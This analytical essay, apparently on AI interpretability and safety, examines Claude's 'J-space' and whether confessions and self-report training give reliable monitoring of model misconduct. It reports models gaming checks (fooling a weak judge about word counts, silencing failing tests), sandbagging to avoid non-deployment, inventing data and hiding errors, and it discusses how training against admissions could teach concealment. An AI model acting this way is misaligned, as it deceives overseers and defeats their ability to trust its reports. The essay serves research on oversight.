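J-space patterns can also determine a choice. In one test, Claude saw a series of choices ending in A, was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to reply with A or B. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these patterns reversed Claude's choice in both cases.

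Together with the earlier swaps of Spanish for French and France for China, this is the best evidence so far that a model's statements and its silent reasoning can share internal variables. But most of the statements were about the text, not how the model had reached an answer. A more direct test would swap "spider" for "ant", keep the printed answer at 8, and ask Claude which animal it had thought of. If it said "ant", the report would have come from the edited state rather than the printed answer.

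The injection test comes closer to a report of a state. When the researchers injected the vector for "lightning" during the user's message, Claude later reported a thought about lightning, but did not mention lightning earlier in its reply. They then disabled 1% of the attention heads in the layers where the J-space is active, choosing those best at carrying J-space patterns between positions. Correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, but did not fall when the researchers disabled the same number of random heads.

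### Actions that bypass the reported variable

Claude can also use information without using the copy it reports. The researchers gave it passages with lines of roughly equal length and set it three tasks. In each task, they edited the J-space so that any number in the forties became the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space while reading | Effect of the edit |
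|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with lines of the same length | None | No change in where the line broke |
| State how long a line is | At 20 positions | "46" became "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | "F" became "S" |

Results were similar across 11 passages. Claude must track the length to break a line in the right place, but it does not need a number in the J-space. The number appears there only when Claude must state the length or work something out from it.

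The line break and the stated length would agree on any ordinary passage, but they do not both depend on the number that the researchers edited. Both may still depend on an earlier character count stored outside the J-space. Editing that count would show whether they do.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory inspired Anthropic's experiments, and their colleagues compare such results with findings about people. They point out that a visual illusion can change what people say they see without necessarily changing how they reach for the object. They also cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

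### What survives without the J-space

To see what else depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest word vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. But Claude could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

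The edited model did worse on mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. The researchers suggest that written steps partly substitute for the J-space.

Removing the J-space also changed how Claude described its own experience. Its descriptions remained fluent but became flatter and more mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. Claude's description of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space seems to support language about experience in general, so the result is not good evidence that Claude's descriptions of itself accurately report an internal state.

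### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses to speak, changing what it would say about a situation might change what it does in that situation. Anthropic tested this with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, cut each one off at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave the model 20 principles from the document that sets out Anthropic's values for Claude and had it answer with a reflection on the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections. In one case, the model had replaced part of a program with a line that silenced a failing test, and the reflection called this deceptive.

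The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, Claude had to summarise an AI agent's progress from 27 long transcripts in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The other test put Claude in 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a medical consultant told to promote traditional remedies over better-supported ones. Another model scored the replies from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest).

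After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space while Claude read the test prompts. The researchers removed the vectors for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
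| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the words reduced the benefit of training from 0.18 to 0.03. In the other test, removing them made both models less honest, so the benefit fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in that test must have come from patterns outside the word list or from changes the lens did not detect.

In earlier experiments, training models on choices changed their self-descriptions. Here, training the statements changed the actions, as we would expect if the two share internal variables. But training on thousands of ethical reflections might make a model more honest for many reasons. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in the same collection of commentaries that many theories of how language models work could have motivated this method, so its success is weak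 evidence for Anthropic's theory.

The ablation is more specific evidence, but Nanda's objection to another experiment in the paper also applies to it. Removing the vector for "honest" also makes the model less likely to write "honest", so an admission may have become harder to write even if the deliberation before it was unchanged. It would help to remove the vectors for the same number of unrelated words from the trained model, and to remove those for the ethical words only while the model reads the prompt.

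### How far the workspace comparison goes

Anthropic compares its findings with global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person can report a piece of information and reason with it once a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Anthropic found similar wiring in Claude. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as read from or write to ordinary patterns.

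Dehaene and colleagues distinguish two abilities that the theory associates with consciousness. One is global availability, meaning that many processes can use the same information. The other is self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and reasons with it. Dehaene and Naccache consider the evidence for global availability strong but call the signs of self-monitoring preliminary. They suggest testing whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge.

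Dehaene and Naccache also note differences from the brain. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate and can sustain themselves, but a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while the J-space can contain about 25 active patterns, though many of those overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at once.

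In another commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some patterns are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these patterns belong to one system. The lens selects patterns that can affect later words, and these patterns might have wide effects for different reasons. If so, a statement about a country and a statement about a plan could each use a variable that the model's reasoning also uses, even if the model has no common mechanism for reporting.

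Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model named. In two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the team could not rule out that the effect came from overlap between the two patterns. They suspect the questions were too easy. Their tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable than Claude.

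The lens has several limits. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all. It lists active words but doesn't show how they relate. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, which may be a failure of the lens or a fact about the model. The researchers also don't know what causes a pattern to enter the J-space.

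### Being caused by a state and being about it

An internal state can cause a report without being what the report is about, as with the blow to the head that makes someone think of a dog, or the stimulated neurons in Lindsey's "love" example. In a real case from the injection test, the researchers began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, although they had injected nothing. The most likely next word was "elephant". Using the lens, they found that "elephant" had already been active while Claude read the prompt, so they suspected that Claude takes its answer partly from the J-space. If so, a real internal state caused the report, and the report named that state's content correctly but was wrong that the thought had been injected.

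Swapping patterns can show which state a report depends on, but not whether the network represents that state as its own. A pattern for "spider" may represent only the animal, and a model can output "spider" by putting that pattern into words. To report that it was thinking about a spider, in the sense Lindsey's fourth criterion requires, the network would also need to represent the thinking. Anthropic's researchers say it is unclear whether J-space patterns represent other internal states or are just more accessible representations of the world.

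Some J-space patterns seem to describe the model's own processing. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "thinking" and "focused" as well as "orange". When they told it not to think about something, the forbidden concept usually appeared anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in a version of the model trained only to predict text. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept.

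These words might mean that the network had detected its failure to suppress the thought. They might instead be a response to the instruction, since people who try not to think of something usually fail, and a model could learn that from text. Researchers could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the J-space while keeping the instruction the same. If "damn" still appeared, it would not be a report of the failure.

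## What this means for monitoring by self-report

People can't read everything a model does when it works alone for hours, so developers have begun training models to report their own misconduct. These reports matter most in cases that nobody has checked. Most tests of such reports have measured whether they agree with the model's conduct, and few have tested whether they depend on what caused it.

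### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message prompts the model to produce a second output, a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing any reward it gained by cheating.

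OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model had broken instructions in 22% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess to a fifth of its violations.

In another experiment, the model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions nevertheless became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the expected rewards. Honesty pays best when:

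P(judge accepts a true confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

A wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points to the sentence, so a true confession is a safe choice. The argument for confessing is weaker when the judge would almost never find the misconduct. If the judge accepts 99% of false denials but only 95% of true confessions, because some confessions are hard to follow, denial earns more reward on average. Training might then favour reports that the judge would believe, like those of the human simulator in the diamond example.

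These experiments tested whether the model's self-reports agreed with its outputs. The model could report that its word count was wrong by rereading the sentence and counting, without using whatever led it to add the false number.

Two of Barak and colleagues' results suggest that confessions are better at describing what a model did than why it did it. In one test, the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Confession training seemed to make full admissions less common on this test. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to the wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a high score. In another test, on data that mostly concerned the influence of a hint or bias, monitors that read a confession did worse in many cases than monitors that read the chain of thought.

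Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model still has access to the activations behind its answer, though it may not use them. They suggest comparing confessions about the model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's, but had not yet done so. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have examined the internals of a confession-trained model to find out what its confessions depend on.

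### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple mistakes. They used each of 385 factual questions twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in the system prompt, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and an instruction to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 never reported having one. The trained model nearly always did, with false alarms in at most 1% of runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives it reported with the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task,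 and none from the original.

The model achieved its secret objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but reported the objective whether or not it succeeded, so its reports matched its instructions even when its actions did not. Because the objective was in the prompt, the reports could depend on the prompt directly, and the reports and actions need not share any variable computed later.

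The trained model also answered questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected secret objectives only slightly less well than on its own tasks, so most of its success did not depend on having produced the actions itself. However, it recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by a harmless cover story in the prompt.

Changes to the training data provide some evidence about what the self-reports depend on. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers as text and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details on any task. It apparently had to learn to give the wrong answers too. Another version used questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its mistaken answers true preserved much of the effect, while training it to call them false removed most of it. The training therefore seems to link the report to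 what the model represents as true rather than to what is actually true.

This evidence is indirect and has other possible explanations. Training the model to give wrong answers also makes its later admissions less accurate, so the admission training has more to correct and may change the network more. The full training also reduced GPT-4.1's general compliance with system prompts, from 72% to 61% in one test, which may have made it more likely to reveal a secret. Li and colleagues leave studying the changes inside the network to future work.

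### Adapters that describe learned habits

Another approach is to train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit. They then attached it to 56 new versions trained not to admit their habits. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 gave at least one correct description.

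When applied to a new model, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter often described habits from its own training that the model did not have. In a model with 52 related habits, it revealed 16 but never the goal behind them, which was to score well with a reward model. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to build dependence into the training. They calculated a behaviour direction, v, by averaging a fine-tuned model's activations on its training prompts and subtracting the average on ordinary prompts. They then trained an adapter to keep the activations, h, partly aligned with v while the model answered general questions about itself. The main term in the loss at each layer was:

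max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

This term penalises the adapter until the cosine similarity reaches 0.2. Another term keeps the reports in coherent English, because aligning the activations with v could otherwise make the model perform the habit, such as answering in French, instead of describing it.

The researchers tested seven hidden habits in versions of Qwen3-14B, along with a control that had none. They asked each question five times and counted a success if any reply described the habit. The new adapter's average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' method. It named a wrong habit in 29% of all replies, compared with 59% for theirs.

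Unlike most work on these schemes, this study also tested what the reports depended on. When the researchers replaced v with a random direction of similar geometry, the adapter produced no correct reports. They also trained separate adapters at five stages as a model learned to answer in French after a trigger. The success rate was at most 8% before the model had properly learned the habit and above 50% afterwards. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports must have depended on what the model had learned.

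This is good evidence that the report depends on the learned state, and the drift into French suggests v affects the conduct too. But because training pushes the activations towards v, the adapter may store information about the habit in its own parameters. Attaching the finished adapter to a model that never learned the habit would test this. If the model still reported the habit, the report would not depend on that model's state.

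The reports also described the habit without its trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that correct descriptions often came with an invented trigger, such as a user's greeting in Spanish. Someone relying on these reports to monitor the model would know what it might do but could be wrong about when.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) train agents to flag their own misconduct as it happens.

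### An audit that cannot distinguish two models

In a hypothetical example, two coding models sometimes cheat by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In each model, an internal variable encodes whether the plan is to solve the problem or just to pass the tests, and this variable affects the code. Model A's report of whether it cheated depends on the same variable. Model B reports cheating whenever it has edited a test file, a shortcut that worked in training because most cheating involved such an edit.

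In an audit of 1,000 tasks, each model cheats on 200 and admits to 190 of them, so each report catches 95% of the misconduct. Each model also wrongly reports cheating on 8 of the 800 honest tasks. An auditor who doesn't know which design a model has can use the result to update the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | shared cause) / P(result | shortcut)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both designs catch each case of cheating with probability 0.95, the probability of exactly 190 admissions is about 0.13 under either design. The false alarms are also equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An auditor who thought the designs equally likely before the audit should still think so afterwards, and a larger audit of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

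An auditor can test whether a model's conduct and its report share a cause by changing the suspected cause. The auditor takes an honest run, keeps the code and the rest of the transcript fixed, and patches the variable suspected of driving both to "just pass the tests" before the model writes its report. Suppose the patch produces an admission 80% of the time if there is a shared cause. If the report comes from a shortcut instead, suppose it still produces one 2% of the time, because any patch can disturb the output. One admission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.02, or 40, which raises the probability of a shared cause from 50% to about 98%. The auditor should also make the patch while the model writes the code, to check that the variable affects the conduct.

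When conditions change, Model A catches the cases in which the plan variable correctly encodes cheating, while Model B catches those that involve an edited test file.

| Conditions | Cheating that the plan variable encodes correctly | Cheating that edits a test file | Model A catches | Model B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Most test files locked | 95% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
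| Unclear instructions | 40% | 95% | 40% | 95% |

When most test files are locked, the models usually cheat by writing the expected results into the program, and Model B's report then misses 90% of the cheating. If Model B still cheats on 20% of tasks and has the same false-alarm rate, it has cheated on 18.5% of the tasks for which it reports nothing wrong, compared with 1.2% under the audit's conditions. A clean report therefore provides almost no reassurance, although it looks the same as a clean report from the audit.

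### Dependence and independence

A shared cause can also make the self-report wrong, as in the last row of the table. When the instructions are unclear, the network may encode rewriting a test as part of solving the problem. The same faulty variable then produces both the misconduct and a report that nothing is wrong. Model B's report flags most of these cases because it doesn't use that variable.

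For monitoring, a self-report's description of what the model did and why should therefore depend on the variables that caused the behaviour, but its judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable should come from an evaluation that does not simply reuse the judgement that allowed it. For example, the model could identify its plan to rewrite a test by reading the variables that encoded the plan, then check the plan against its instructions again.

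The evaluation can be only partly independent if the same network performs it. Suppose the original judgement and the later evaluation each miss 5% of violations, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is:

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

If two evaluations each fail 5% of the time and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail together 0.25% of the time when ρ is 0, about 2.6% when ρ is 0.5 and 5% when ρ is 1. The second evaluation adds nothing when ρ is 1. Fleming and Daw's models of error detection in people lead to a similar conclusion.

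Independence alone is not enough, because a separate evaluation can be poor, like the digit matching that small models used to check sums.

OpenAI found that nearly all of a model's failures to confess came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. A report that reused a faulty judgement would fail in this way, and so would a fresh evaluation by a network that lacked the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Correcting the variable that encodes the faulty judgement, while keeping the transcript fixed, would help distinguish the two cases, because only a report that reused the variable should improve.

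### Whether training could pull reports and conduct apart

Confession training rewards the answer and the confession separately, so admitting misconduct does not lower the reward for the answer. But both outputs still come from the same parameters, so training that changes one can change the other, even if neither reward is designed to link them.

Training that targets either a model's conduct or its reports does not necessarily make the reports less accurate. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the answers became more deceptive while the confessions became more accurate. Li and colleagues' training made GPT-4.1 admit to its secret objectives without significantly changing how often it achieved them. In Guo and colleagues' study, the model's explanations even followed changes in its answers that the labels did not describe, although only under some training conditions. But reports are not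 guaranteed to stay accurate, since Kocielnik and colleagues could steer a model's self-description and its behaviour in opposite directions.

Training meant to improve a model's conduct can also make its self-reports out of date. If developers penalise edits to test files, a model like Model B may learn to cheat in other ways but still check only for those edits when it reports. Its reports would then miss the new cheating. Continuing confession training alongside the other training might prevent this, but only if the judge can recognise the new way of cheating.

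Penalising admissions is probably more dangerous. If developers punish misconduct whenever the model admits to it, they reward hiding it. The network might keep its information about the misconduct and learn to suppress the admission, or it might lose the connection that let it report the misconduct. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied agents without confession training and could partly predict a false report from the agent's activations before the agent wrote it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suggest that some training against disclosure removes much of a model's ability to describe its own behaviour.

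Developers may be able to recover a suppressed report with the right question or further training. If the connection between the report and the behavior is gone, a new question will not help, and they will need other evidence, such as logs of what the model did.

Developers have already seen models withhold information. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. 李's *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes a model that could not find the data it needed, invented plausible historical numbers, and concealed this until someone asked directly. In another case, a model wrote summaries that included instructions to hide its errors from the user. The headline of Garfinkle's (2026) *Fortune* article, *'Be transparent only if asked'*, quotes a similar instruction.

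A request for a confession might have revealed the invented figures, because it is a direct question. An instruction to hide errors is harder to deal with, because it becomes part of the text the model reads as it continues the task. It could affect both the work and a later confession, even one that would otherwise have been honest.

### Using reports without proof of a shared mechanism

Developers do not claim to have shown that their models' reports share a mechanism with the conduct they describe. OpenAI calls confessions a proof of concept and presents them as one of several layers of protection. Confessions can still be useful, because an admission often points to something people can check. If a model reports editing a test, a developer can look at the file, whatever mechanism produced the report.

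Developers can use confessions throughout training, not just on special safety tests, because the judge does not need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule. Confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning before its answer, which would help if future models' reasoning became harder to read. A known average accuracy may be enough for finding flawed training tasks or choosing which transcripts to inspect.

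Relying on a clean report requires much more confidence. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Some useful checks require no access to the network's internals. Developers can vary the surface signs of misconduct, as in the example with locked test files, and see whether the catch rate stays the same. They can also remove a suspected cause. If deleting the sentence about the 50% threshold stops a model from giving wrong answers on purpose, that sentence was a cause, and a good confession should include it. Finally, developers can compare confessions about the model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's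 transcripts to see how much of the accuracy could come from the text alone.

Stronger evidence requires changing an internal state while the text stays the same. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave models identical transcripts and injected a pattern for pain, sadness or fear into their activations, or injected nothing. The models never named the injected state without special training, but with an adapter trained for this, they identified the right condition in all 40 new tasks. Only the activations differed, so these reports must have depended on them.

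That experiment shows that training can make a report depend on a state that is absent from the text. But the injected states had not caused the conduct in the transcripts. An experiment on confessions would patch a variable that did cause the misconduct, such as the plan to pass the tests without solving the problem, and measure the effect on both the conduct and the confession. It would use the same controls as other patching experiments.

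Developers could start by testing a small open model trained to confess, because they can change its activations freely. Finding a shared mechanism there would show that confession training can produce one, but not that it had done so in a larger model. Developers would also need to repeat the test after further training, which could change what the confession depends on without changing its accuracy in the original audit.
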